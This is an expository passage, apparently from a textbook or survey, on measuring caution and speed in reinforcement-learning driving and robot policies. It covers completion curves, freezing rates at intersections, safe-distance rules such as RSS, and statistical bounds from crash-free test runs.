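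An evaluation that ends at the deadline can also miss danger that appears just after it. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in 300 steps. The version that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. This "photo finish" gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. An evaluator can detect this behavior by letting the simulation run past the deadline.

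If the time limit exists only to make training convenient, Pardo and colleagues recommend a different correction. When an episode times out, programmers often drop the estimated value of the next state from updates like those of Sarsa and Q-learning, which teaches the agent that nothing after the limit matters. Partial-episode bootstrapping keeps that value, so the agent learns to plan for the time after the limit. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot this way on episodes of at most 200 steps. It then hopped for the full million steps allowed in seven test runs across 40 training seeds. Without the correction, the longest test run lasted 7,238 steps.

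### Switching between a timid and an aggressive driver

Queue of Cars gives an agent two actions with known risks. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, posed a similar choice in traffic, where the risk depends on what another car does. They built five scenarios:

- **Cross traffic:** the car crosses a junction where a building hides the other car.
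- **Halting car:** the car ahead sometimes stops abruptly.
- **Wrong direction:** an oncoming car cuts into the lane.
- **Unprotected turn:** the car turns left across traffic that a truck conceals.
- **Merge:** the car enters a gap that another driver may accelerate to close.

The H-REIL method has two levels. The lower level consists of a timid and an aggressive driving policy, each trained by imitation learning, which means copying recorded examples. The timid policy slows down at the slightest risk of an accident, while the aggressive one drives fast and often collides. The upper level is a policy trained by reinforcement learning that chooses which one drives every few time steps. Its reward falls with each time step and falls very sharply after a collision.

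The two styles are partly artificial. In four scenarios the examples came from hand-written rules, and only the merging scenario used recordings of a person who drove timidly or aggressively on request. Cao and colleagues also balanced speed and safety in the reward so that the upper policy couldn't do well by always picking one style. Comparing average rewards therefore favours switching between styles to some extent by design.

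Crash rates and completion times are more informative. Cao and colleagues ran each policy 100 times per scenario in CARLA. On average, the other car was absent or could not collide in half of the runs, and they calculated crash rates only from the rest. H-REIL crashed about as rarely as the timid policy and finished sooner. It crashed less often than the aggressive policy, a policy that switched at random, and one trained on a mixture of timid and aggressive examples. In a simpler two-dimensional simulator, H-REIL usually chose the timid style where a collision was possible and the aggressive style elsewhere.

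The random policy is a useful comparison because it also mixes the two styles. In Queue of Cars at 15 steps, choosing between them by coin toss beats both always waiting and always overtaking. Mixing doesn't always help, though. Cao and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which either style alone earns nothing, random switching does worse, and well-timed switching earns a point at every step. They also prove that the best possible switching policy is at least as good as either style alone, because it could always stay with one of them. A trained policy may fall short of this best policy.

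For the cross-traffic scenario, Cao and colleagues plotted the share of 500 CARLA runs in which the car arrived safely within each time limit. The aggressive policy had the highest completion rate at short limits, but its curve levelled off because the remaining runs had ended in crashes. H-REIL had the best overall balance of safety and speed. An average completion time would have been misleading for the mixed-imitation policy, because its arrivals formed two groups, one at 20 to 22 seconds and the other at 25 to 28. It had learned to drive somewhat aggressively in some runs and somewhat timidly in others, without learning when each style was appropriate.

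These curves have the same general shape as those in Queue of Cars, but the test differs. If the 500 runs were split evenly between dangerous and safe settings, as usual, an aggressive policy that crashed in every dangerous run could still complete about half of the total. The height at which its curve levels off would therefore understate how dangerous the policy is when another car is in the way.

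H-REIL's upper policy switches in response to danger. It observes positions, speeds and camera images but not the remaining time, so it would drive the same way however close the deadline was.

Cao and colleagues also asked 49 people, recruited online, to rate driving in the merge scenario on a scale from 1 to 7. The clips showed 18 trips by each of four policies: H-REIL, timid, aggressive and mixed imitation. The raters preferred H-REIL to each of the others (p < 0.005 in every comparison). These ratings are evidence about how the driving looks to an observer in one scenario, but they don't measure the distance the car kept. If each person rated many clips, the ratings were not independent, and the statistical test would overstate the evidence.

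### Completion curves since 2025

Driving studies still often use a single time limit. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), for example, reports completion of its CARLA overtaking test within one limit, so the reader can't tell how the completion rate would change with more time.

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of the alternative from robotics in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They trained simulated robot arms to copy people who had operated the arms remotely. Each test ran until the first success or for 200 seconds, and they recorded the time of that success so that they could apply any shorter limit to the same runs. The results below are from a task that involves placing a square nut on a rod, with the largest training sets.

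| People the policy copied | Success within 25 seconds | Success within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 55% | 57% |
| Inexperienced operators | 35% | 52% |

Three-quarters of the apparent gap in value between the two groups' demonstrations disappeared with the longer time limit. In a second task, moving a can between bins, only about a quarter of the gap disappeared, so late finishes don't explain every low score. The slower policies weren't necessarily more cautious. They had copied slow operators and took nearly twice as long between grasping the nut and placing it. A curve that rises late is evidence of slowness, but an evaluator needs a distance or a crash rate to find out whether the slowness made the policy safer.

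Guo and colleagues recommend reporting either success rates at several time limits or throughput, the number of successes per unit of running time, with each failure counted as taking the full time limit. With a limit of 100 seconds, the policies that had copied inexperienced operators still had 26% lower throughput, although their success rate was only five percentage points lower.

Training and testing can use different time limits. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes agents that steer a medical device through simulated blood vessels. Training episodes stopped after 200 steps, about 27 seconds, to save computing time. Test episodes could last 450 steps, so slow runs that would still reach the target didn't count as failures.

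A longer time limit doesn't always raise the success rate. In *MotorMind* (2026), a robot controlled by a general vision-language model completed 66.7% of its tasks with a limit of either 300 or 450 seconds, but 50% with 900 seconds and 60% with 3,600. On one task in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026), a learned controller succeeded 99.5% of the time with a limit of 25 steps and 96% with 100. Within a single set of runs, the share that have reached the goal by a given time cannot fall as that time increases. If the curve falls, the evaluators either ran the policy again for each limit or judged success at the end of the run, when the robot may have undone its own work. Curves measured in these different ways are not directly comparable.

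Applying a new limit to old runs also can't show how a policy would behave if it received the limit as an input. Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, tested this with a robot that searches a building for objects and receives a countdown of its remaining moves. Any robot may find more objects by searching for longer, so a higher count with a larger budget would prove little. They therefore kept the building, starting point and target the same and changed only the budget stated in the instruction. The robot took substantially different routes instead of extending the same one. In one building it found 1 of 16 chairs with 150 moves, 13 with 400 and all 16 with 800.

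That search involved no hazards, but the same test would work for measuring caution. An evaluator could replay one traffic scene, change only the stated deadline, and record whether the car's smallest distance from other traffic shrinks. A countdown alone may not be enough to make a model behave sensibly. In a pilot test by Meher and colleagues, an existing navigation model that they had not trained for this purpose sometimes took more actions when they gave it a shorter limit.

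Completion curves are comparable only if they count the same events as completion. Cao and colleagues don't count a trip as completed if the car crashes. In *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of shipping in the Singapore Strait, a ship succeeds if it comes close enough to its destination within the time window. A collision doesn't end the run or cancel the arrival, and the paper reports collisions separately. Learned policies could reach most destinations but collided in 20% to 45% of runs, so many ships may have collided and still arrived on time. Adding a safety layer that forecasts nearby traffic and adjusts the ship's movements reduced collisions to between 1% and 3%.

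*ScanDreamer* (2026), a study of drone navigation, reports separate rates for successes, collisions and timeouts. It also counts timeouts that end within two metres of the goal as a separate category. Combining these with timeouts in which the drone never left the start would hide the difference between a policy that might need a little more time and one that is freezing.

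## Crossing intersections: crash rate, crossing time and freezing

A driver turning left at a junction without traffic lights has to pick a gap in the traffic. Waiting at the line is nearly always safe, so studies of intersections usually report crossing time as well as crashes, and some also report how often the car freezes.

### Ruling out risky actions before learning

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) deals with safety and speed separately. The simulated car turns left across the path of a pedestrian, another car or both. At each step it can brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate. The pedestrian's speed and the other car's acceleration vary at random, and either road user may appear partway through the run.

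Safety comes first, through model checking, a family of methods for computing whether a system meets a formal requirement. Here the requirement is that the car reaches its goal, 20 metres from the junction, without a collision on the way. Let P(s, a) be the highest probability of meeting it that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. The computation starts with P at 1 in the goal states and 0 everywhere else, and repeats this update until the values settle:

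P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′|s, a) max P(s′, a′)

This is the first-step equation from the cliff example, with the best next action in place of a fixed policy. An action is acceptable if its P exceeds 0.9999. The agent then learns to cross quickly by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of values with a neural network. It may choose only among acceptable actions, even when it explores at random. If none is acceptable, it takes the safest one.

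The method needs a list of states, so Bouton and colleagues divided the road into 2-metre cells and the speeds into small steps. Modelling all three road users together would have given more than 23 million combinations, so they solved the pedestrian and car problems separately. In the joint scenario, they allowed only actions acceptable in both.

Each policy ran 10,000 times. "Safe random" picks randomly from the acceptable actions. "Ordinary RL" isn't limited to those actions and learns from a penalty for crashing.

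| Policy | Pedestrian: crashes, steps to goal | Car: crashes, steps to goal | Both: crashes, steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe random | 0.00%, 77.1 | 0.00%, 76.3 | 0.00%, 87.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 | 2.18%, 26.6 | 3.62%, 42.1 |
| Ordinary RL | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.96%, 22.2 |
| Safe RL | 0.00%, 17.2 | 0.00%, 22.4 | 0.00%, 28.5 |

In the pedestrian scenario, safe random and safe RL have the same crash rate, so the test shows no difference in safety between them. Safe random takes about 77 steps to cross, though, while safe RL takes about 17. Both policies are safe because their actions are restricted, and learning only reduces the crossing time.

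The restriction itself slows crossing in some scenarios but not in others. With only a pedestrian, safe RL is both safer and faster than ordinary RL. Bouton and colleagues argue that the restriction makes learning easier because the agent no longer has to discover which actions are dangerous. With only a car, safe RL takes 7.6 steps longer per crossing and avoids one crash in every 500 crossings, or about 3,800 extra steps for each crash avoided. With both a car and a pedestrian, it takes about 660 extra steps for each crash avoided.

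The threshold of 0.9999 limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole trip. P(s, a) assumes that the car drives as safely as possible after the current action, but the learned policy may then choose another action that meets the threshold without being the safest. If each step of a 77-step crossing carried a 0.009% risk of a crash, every action would meet the threshold, but the whole crossing would carry a risk of about 0.7%. Risk evidently didn't build up like this in the simulations, or the safe random policy would have crashed about 69 times in 10,000 runs. P(s, a) also relies on a model of how other road users behave, and real road users may behave worse.

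### Buying speed with risk

Bouton and colleagues traced a trade-off curve between crash rate and crossing time by training a policy for the joint scenario with each combination of crash and step penalties. The penalty ranged from 1 to 5 points for a crash and from 0 to 0.05 points for each step, while the reward for reaching the goal was always 1 point.

A higher charge per step buys speed with risk because it makes waiting expensive while leaving the price of a crash unchanged. Suppose a crash loses 1 point and also forfeits the 1 point for arriving, so it costs 2 in total. The car can enter a narrow gap now or wait ten steps for a clear road. At 0.01 per step, waiting costs 0.1, so the gap is worth taking if its crash risk is below 5%. At 0.05 per step, waiting costs 0.5, and the car should accept a risk of up to 25%. (This ignores discounting, which makes waiting slightly more expensive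 still.)

Raising the crash penalty has the opposite effect, but only up to a point. At a penalty of 5, the car stayed at its starting position, probably because learning failed and not because staying was a sensible response to the reward. A crash then loses the agent 6 points in total, so setting off is better than staying put whenever the crash risk is below one in six, and ordinary RL in the table crashed in about 1% of runs. An untrained agent crashes far more often, and this one may have stopped setting off before it became good enough at crossing to benefit.

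Safe RL reached combinations of speed and safety that no setting of the ordinary reward achieved. A penalty per step can make it cross faster, but it still chooses only among actions that have already passed the safety test.

### Counting the cars that never cross

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, report freezing as a result of its own. Their car turns left, goes straight or turns right at a busy simulated junction, and has 25 seconds to get across. The frozen rate is whatever remains after crashes and successes:

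frozen rate = 1 − crash rate − success rate

Leaving the road counts as a crash, and a late arrival counts as freezing.

Their method, ARSAC, adds two safe critics, networks that estimate the future safety cost of an action, and uses the higher estimate to favour caution. The simulator assigns that cost when the predicted paths of the agent's car and another vehicle overlap, with both vehicles enlarged by 20% to 50% to allow for prediction errors. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds 0.05, the program adjusts the action in small steps until the estimate falls below that threshold, up to a maximum of 50 steps. The threshold is a limit on predicted cost, not a 5% chance of crashing.

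Leng and colleagues compared ARSAC with four other methods. CPO and SAC-Lag also learn under a limit on safety cost, while PPO-RS and SAC-RS receive an extra penalty for getting very close to another vehicle. According to the text, they ran 500 test episodes for each task and trained each method five times, or three times according to the captions of the learning curves. The table lists crash, success and frozen rates, in that order, as percentages.

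| Method | Left turn | Straight on | Right turn | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 38.4 / 61.6 / 0.0 | 20.8 / 79.2 / 0.0 | 18.6 / 81.0 / 0.4 | 10.7 m/s |
| PPO-RS | 31.4 / 68.6 / 0.0 | 14.4 / 85.6 / 0.0 | 16.8 / 82.4 / 0.8 | 9.9 m/s |
| SAC-RS | 17.6 / 80.8 / 1.6 | 12.8 / 86.2 / 1.0 | 10.6 / 87.8 / 1.6 | 9.6 m/s |
| SAC-Lag | 17.4 / 80.4 / 2.2 | 11.6 / 87.2 / 1.2 | 8.8 / 89.6 / 1.6 | 9.3 m/s |
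| ARSAC | 2.8 / 95.8 / 1.4 | 1.6 / 98.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 99.6 / 0.0 | 8.4 m/s |

ARSAC crashes least and is the slowest on average, but it rarely freezes, so its low crash rate doesn't come from refusing to cross. A frozen rate of zero doesn't by itself make a policy good, since CPO never froze on a left turn but crashed in 38% of them. Unlike these rates, post-encroachment time, which the Mcity tests use, measures how narrowly a car missed the others.

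ARSAC also has an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the vehicles that matter most. Leng and colleagues tested the two additions separately, and the left-turn results show what each contributes.

| Version | Crash rate | Success rate | Frozen rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 20.4% | 79.2% | 0.4% |
| Safe critic only | 13.2% | 84.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention only | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
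| Both (ARSAC) | 2.8% | 95.8% | 1.4% |

Attention alone removes most of the crashes and all of the freezing, which suggests that it makes the policy better at reading traffic rather than more cautious. Adding the safe critic lowers the crash rate by another 2.0 percentage points but raises the success rate by only 0.6. The other 1.4 points are frozen runs, which crash rates alone would not show. The crash rates of these two versions vary by more than a percentage point between training runs, so the split between successes and frozen runs is approximate.

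Other studies classify the same outcomes differently. *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026) defines the collision rate as 100% minus the success rate and counts timeouts as failures, so a car that freezes raises the collision rate. By that definition, ARSAC's crash rate on left turns would be 4.2% instead of 2.8%. During training, *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) counts a car as having collided if it slows below 0.1 metres per second inside the junction. This rule discourages cars from stopping there, but the training "collisions" therefore include cars that touched nothing.

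Subtracting the crash and success rates from 100% gives the frozen rate only if no run can count as both a crash and a success. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a study of obstacle avoidance, a collision doesn't end the episode, so a policy can collide in 80% of episodes and still have a success rate near 100%. Subtraction would then give a frozen rate of about −80%. The study therefore reports a safe success rate, which counts only the runs that reach the goal without a collision.

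### Caution at the wrong moment

A car may freeze because its safety constraints conflict. In *BAP-SRL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a car with a cyclist cutting in ahead and another vehicle close behind. Braking protects the cyclist but risks a collision from the rear, and accelerating does the reverse. If training gives the two constraints fixed weights, their corrections to the policy can cancel out, and the car may hesitate or swing between the two responses. Their method instead gives each constraint a weight that rises if the constraint has been hard to satisfy or if a violation looks likely now. Lian and colleagues also found that, in an existing constrained-learning method, the corrections for some pairs of constraints frequently pointed in opposing directions.

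Caution can also freeze a car in one setting but work well in another. Li, Wu and He (2024), in *Act Better by Timing*, combined a learned driver with a conservative planner that looks for a path clear of other cars' predicted movements. Another network estimates how long to delay the learned driver's chosen action. The longer the delay, the more closely the car follows the planner. They tested each driver on 2,000 cases in each setting.

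| Driver | Intersection: success, crossing time | Roundabout: success, crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 89.6%, 11.3 s | 79.7%, 27.3 s |
| Combined driver | 88.1%, 8.5 s | 91.2%, 16.1 s |

At the intersection, the combined driver takes about a quarter less time, and the difference of 1.5 percentage points in success rate could be due to chance in samples of this size. At the roundabout, the planner is slower and less successful. It predicts other cars' paths poorly on the curved road and tends to stop for long periods when it finds no clear path, which Li and colleagues call "action freezing". The published success rates don't show how many failures were crashes and how many were delays.

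The combined driver became more cautious before its crashes. At the intersection, the planner's share of control averaged 49.5% over all time steps, 65.7% in the three seconds before a collision and 85.9% one second before. In one failure that Li and colleagues examine, the planner assumed that a car waiting at the line would stay there. When that car pulled out, full braking came too late. Switching to caution in the last second helps little if the car can no longer avoid a crash.

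### Adjusting caution without retraining

The crash penalty and the penalty per step set a policy's level of caution during training. In *How to Learn from Risk*, Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) note that a fixed penalty is hard to choose, because too high a value makes the policy overcautious and too low a value makes it reckless. Their method adjusts the weight on risk automatically during training, raising it while the policy crashes more often than a set limit. Distributional reinforcement learning allows the level of caution to be chosen after training.

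Ordinary Q-learning estimates the mean return of each action, while distributional Q-learning estimates the full distribution of returns. Suppose a car at a junction can wait, for a guaranteed return of 0.5, or go, for a return of 1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Going has a mean return of 0.6, so a policy that maximises mean return chooses to go.

A more cautious policy gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, the CVaR of going is −1. At α = 0.5, the worst half of outcomes consists of a 0.2 probability of a return of −1 and a 0.3 probability of a return of 1, which gives (−0.2 + 0.3)/0.5 = 0.2. Waiting has a CVaR of 0.5 at every α. The car therefore waits if α is below 0.8 and goes if it is above, so adjusting α can change its behaviour without further learning.

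In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021), Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues applied this to junctions where obstacles hide part of the traffic. They trained one network with a new random α in every episode, so it learned a family of policies from timid to bold. The agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 1 point if a separate safety check intervened.

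The check assumes a worst case in which a hidden car is arriving at top speed from just out of sight, visible cars are up to three standard deviations from their measured positions and speeds, and the car ahead may brake hard. An action passes if the agent's car could still stop before the conflict zone or clear it in time. Otherwise an emergency manoeuvre replaces the action.

No policy crashed in the 30 benchmark scenarios, so the crash rate did not differ between them. Kamran and colleagues instead measured interference, which is the sum of the squared emergency jerk commands divided by the number of runs. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. One emergency command at the limit of 5 m/s³ adds 25 to its run's total. The table compares the distributional policy at its fastest and most comfortable settings with an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN) and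 a rule that always takes the fastest safe action. The noise figure is the standard deviation of the errors in measured distance.

| Policy | No noise, few yielding drivers: time, interference | 2 m noise, few yielding drivers: time, interference | 2 m noise, many yielding drivers: time, interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional, fastest | 9.8 s, 25.0 | 8.8 s, 43.1 | 9.9 s, 33.3 |
| Distributional, most comfortable | 11.7 s, 10.0 | 11.1 s, 25.5 | 12.2 s, 18.8 |
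| DQN | 20.0 s, 10.8 | 21.4 s, 14.2 | 21.3 s, 20.1 |
| Fastest safe action | 7.7 s, 83.6 | 7.8 s, 92.3 | 7.7 s, 103.1 |

At its most comfortable setting, the distributional policy needed between 3.6 and 8 times less interference than the fastest-action rule. Kamran and colleagues describe the increase in average crossing time as slight, but in their table this setting took 43% to 57% longer. Lowering α also reduced the average jerk. The policy needed more interventions when sensor noise was heavier than in training, and a lower α reduced the number.

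Two features of the comparison weaken the case for the method. Kamran and colleagues tried ten values of α on the benchmark and reported the best result for each measure, which favors the distributional policy. The DQN also took about twice as long to cross as the distributional policy at its fastest setting, which is puzzling because CVaR at α = 1 is the mean, so the least cautious distributional policy should have much the same objective as the DQN. At least part of the gap is therefore probably due to how well the networks learned rather than how they treat risk.

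### What zero crashes can prove

If a policy crashes with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, it completes n runs without a crash with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the crash rate after a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Any policy with a crash rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing the same number of trials without a crash.

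| Runs without a crash | Upper bound on the crash rate | Where a test of this size appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Kamran and colleagues |
| 100 | 3.0% | Schmidt and colleagues |
| 500 | 0.6% | Each task in Leng and colleagues |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Bouton and colleagues |

A policy with no crashes in 500 runs could therefore still have a true crash rate of up to 0.6%. ARSAC crashed in 0.4% of right turns, and a policy with that true crash rate would complete 500 runs without a crash about 13% of the time. A policy with no crashes on the same test would therefore not clearly be safer than ARSAC. The same bound applies to freezing, so although ARSAC froze in 0.0% of right turns, its true rate could be up to 0.6%.

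Even 10,000 clean runs are too few to confirm a crash rate below 0.01%, the level that the threshold of 0.9999 suggests. A policy that crashed at exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing all 10,000 without a crash, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound on the crash rate down to 0.01%. Kamran and colleagues' 30 clean scenarios are therefore almost no evidence of a rate that low, and the case for safety rests on the reasoning behind the worst-case check.

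The bound also holds only if the evaluator chose the policy before seeing the results. Schmidt and colleagues tested policies repeatedly during training, over 100 episodes each time. They discarded those with higher crash rates and reported the best return among the rest. On left turns, their method and an ordinary DQN both had crash rates of 0%, but their average returns were 150 and 78, so equal crash rates again did not mean similar performance. Choosing among many policies also makes it easier to find one with no recorded crashes. A policy that crashes in 2% of runs has a 13% chance of completing 100 episodes without a crash, so among 20 such policies, two or three would do so on average. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes removes this bias.

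## Keeping and restoring a safe following distance on the highway

A car on a highway usually has to keep moving and can't wait for a gap in the traffic as it could at a junction. Driving cautiously therefore mainly means keeping a safe distance from the car ahead and restoring it quickly after another car cuts in.

### The safe-distance formula

Wang, Nair and Althoff (2020), in *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated cruise controls with this rule for the smallest safe gap:

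s = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f δ

Here v_f is the follower's speed, v_l is the leader's speed, a is the maximum deceleration of both cars, and δ is the follower's reaction delay. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The first term is therefore the difference between the two cars' braking distances, and the second is the distance the follower covers before it begins to brake. If the gap is larger than s, the follower can stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as possible.

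When both cars travel at the same speed, the first term is zero and the rule requires a time headway of δ. Wang and colleagues set δ to 0.3 seconds and a to 10 m/s², so the rule requires only 9 metres between two cars travelling at 30 metres per second. That is enough only if the follower reacts on time and brakes as hard as the leader. If the leader can brake at 10 m/s² and the follower only at 8 m/s², the gap must be another 11 metres longer.

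### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A self-driving car also needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The researchers wanted a rule that engineers can verify mathematically, because confirming a rate of one death per billion hours by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start over after any change to the planning software.

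No car can avoid every accident, because other cars can hit it. RSS instead requires that a car never cause an accident and that it allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also wanted the rule to permit agile driving, since an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

The RSS following distance has the same structure as the formula above but makes more pessimistic assumptions. The rear car may accelerate throughout its response time and then brake only moderately, while the front car brakes as hard as it can. If the rear car doesn't accelerate and both cars brake equally hard, the two formulas are identical. When the rear car gets too close, RSS requires that, after the response time, it brake at or above a set minimum rate until the distance is safe again.

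*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying a formal model of RSS never collide in the direction of travel. The proof applies only to the model, so the project also produced monitors that check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes.

### One cut-in and two ways of braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second when another, travelling at 25, cuts in 20 metres ahead. With a = 8 m/s² and δ = 0.5 seconds, the formula requires 17.2 + 15 = 32.2 metres, so the gap is 12.2 metres too short. If the new leader immediately braked at 8 m/s², the follower would hit it after 2.3 seconds at a relative speed of 9 metres per second.

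Now suppose the leader stays at 25 metres per second and the follower brakes at a constant rate b. After t seconds of braking:

gap = 20 − 5t + bt²/2

safe distance = ((30 − bt)² − 25²)/16 + 0.5(30 − bt)

The recovery time is the value of t at which the two are equal.

| | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | 1.35 s | 6.2 s |
| Gap at recovery | 16.0 m | 8.2 m |
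| Follower's speed at recovery | 25.9 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Smallest gap, if braking continues at least to the leader's speed | 15.8 m | 7.5 m |
| Smallest time to collision (TTC) | 4.0 s | 3.9 s |

In both cases the gap is smaller at recovery than at the start. The follower recovers because slowing down reduces the distance it needs. Braking at 3 m/s² cuts that distance from 32.2 to 16.0 metres in 1.35 seconds.

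TTC never falls below 3.9 seconds with either response, although the gentler one leaves the car too close for more than four times as long. An evaluator who recorded only the smallest TTC would therefore miss most of the difference in caution.

Harder braking is less comfortable but reduces average speed only slightly. Over the first five seconds, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² until it matches the leader's speed averages 25.8 metres per second, compared with 27.5 for the gentler car. The harder-braking car ends up 8.3 metres further back, a delay of a third of a second. The lasting delay is smaller, because the gentler car still has to drop below the leader's speed to restore a safe distance. Once it has restored that distance, its gap must grow by another 4.3 metres before it can safely return to 25 metres per second.

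Recovery times can be compared only if they are measured with the same safe-distance rule. With the values of a and δ used by Wang and colleagues, the safe distance for the same cut-in is only 22.8 metres, and the recovery times fall to 0.5 and 5.0 seconds.

The discomfort adds up if a car brakes hard every time it gets too close. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared two braking safeguards over 15,000 rounds each in deliberately aggressive simulated traffic. One braked at 4 m/s² whenever the gap fell below the RSS distance. The other, a learned safeguard, acted only if the gap was below that distance and its simulations of the next few seconds suggested that the car needed help.

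| Safeguard | Hard brakes (at least 2.3 m/s²) | Collisions | Reported average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 666 | 61 | 56.2 km/h |
| Learned | 420 | 54 | 59.3 km/h |

The learned safeguard braked hard much less often, but the difference in collisions could be due to chance. The difference in speed is doubtful because the reported travel time with RSS is 127.9 hours, while 15,000 rounds of at most 30 seconds could take no more than 125 hours. The distances driven differ by only 0.2%, so if both cars drove for the same length of time, their average speeds were almost equal.

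### Rewarding distance and speed

Wang and colleagues built the safe distance into the reward of their cruise control. At each step, the controller receives the first of these penalties that applies:

- 1 point for a collision or for driving backwards
- 0.1 × exp(−5 × gap/safe distance) for driving too close
- 0.05 × exp(−5 × own speed/leader's speed) for driving more slowly than the leader when the gap is already safe

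The penalty for driving too close rises steeply as the gap shrinks, from 0.0007 points at the edge of the safe distance to 0.008 at half that distance and nearly 0.1 just before contact. The third penalty discourages the car from falling behind, but it depends on speed, not the size of the gap. A car 100 metres back incurs no penalty if it matches the leader's speed. A car that is too close can also slow below the leader's speed to restore a safe distance without incurring the third penalty.

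They compared this controller with a braking assistant whose only penalty was the 1 point for crashing or reversing. They trained each in three ways: without an adversary, with a second learning agent controlling the car ahead, and with falsification. Falsification searches for starting positions and movements of the car ahead that make the controller break a stated safety rule, and training then continues on those cases. The table shows collision rates over 28,037 test scenarios based on recorded German highway traffic, averaged over ten training seeds.

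| Training | Braking assistant | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Learned adversary | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| Falsification | 0.015% | 0% |

Adding the distance and speed penalties without an adversary reduced collisions by a factor of 19. Falsification reduced them further, and the cars spent fewer steps closer than the safe distance. Wang and colleagues explain that a learned adversary searches for situations with low rewards, which may not be dangerous, whereas falsification searches for violations.

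In ordinary training and testing, every scenario began with at least the safe distance between the cars. The results therefore measure how well the controllers keep a safe distance when the car ahead changes speed, but give little evidence of how well they restore it after another car cuts in.

### A 2026 claim of safety without lost speed

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, claim that their method, MoE-RM-SRL, improves both safety and efficiency. During training, the car earns a reward for speed only while it is a safe distance from the car ahead or, during a lane change, from the cars ahead and behind in both lanes.

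The second part filters the car's actions. A network selects speeding up, holding speed, slowing down or changing lanes. If a table of safe actions rules out that choice, another network selects from the remaining actions, and so on through up to 11 networks. If the car is too close only to the vehicle ahead, it may slow down or change lanes. If the vehicle behind is also too close and the next lane isn't free, then under the table, it must hold its speed. RSS would instead require it to brake for the vehicle ahead.

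Yan and colleagues trained the two-lane policies at density level C and tested them at all six levels in CARLA, with 100 episodes per condition.

| Density level | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 44 |
| Headway | 20–30 m | 15–25 m | 10–20 m | 8–16 m | 6–12 m | 5–10 m |

Each surrounding car was equally likely to be aggressive, normal or cautious, with a desired headway of one, two or three car lengths respectively. Only aggressive and cautious cars could change lanes. In a separate adversarial test, a nearby car in the next lane could force its way in, with a probability of 1/9 if it was aggressive, 1/27 if cautious and zero if normal, or about 5% on average.

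The study has seven baselines. One is the average performance of ten people in a driving simulator, and another, RM-RL, uses the distance-based reward without the filter. The paper plots the results for these two but gives no numbers for them in its main comparison. The table shows the other five.

| Method | Collision-free, two lanes | Collision-free, two lanes with forced cut-ins | Collision-free, motorway exit | Took the exit |
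|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL: ordinary deep Q-network | 8.6% | 5.0% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| ET-RL: rule-based expert takes over in danger | 89.1% | 78.1% | 97.8% | 0.1% |
| LM-RL: learns under a safety constraint | 96.9% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| SR-RL: picks the best action that passes a safety check | 100% | 38.0% | 99.7% | 42.3% |
| MP-RL: SR-RL adapted to more road layouts | 100% | 87.5% | 99.4% | 50.2% |
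| MoE-RM-SRL | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 80.2% |

In ordinary two-lane traffic, MoE-RM-SRL, SR-RL and MP-RL all completed every episode without a collision. MoE-RM-SRL's advantages appear when other cars force their way in and when it has to leave the motorway. Its protection in the forced cut-in test depends mostly on the multi-network filter. Removing the filter lowered its collision-free rate from 92.9% to 38.8%, while removing the distance-based reward lowered it only to 87.1%.

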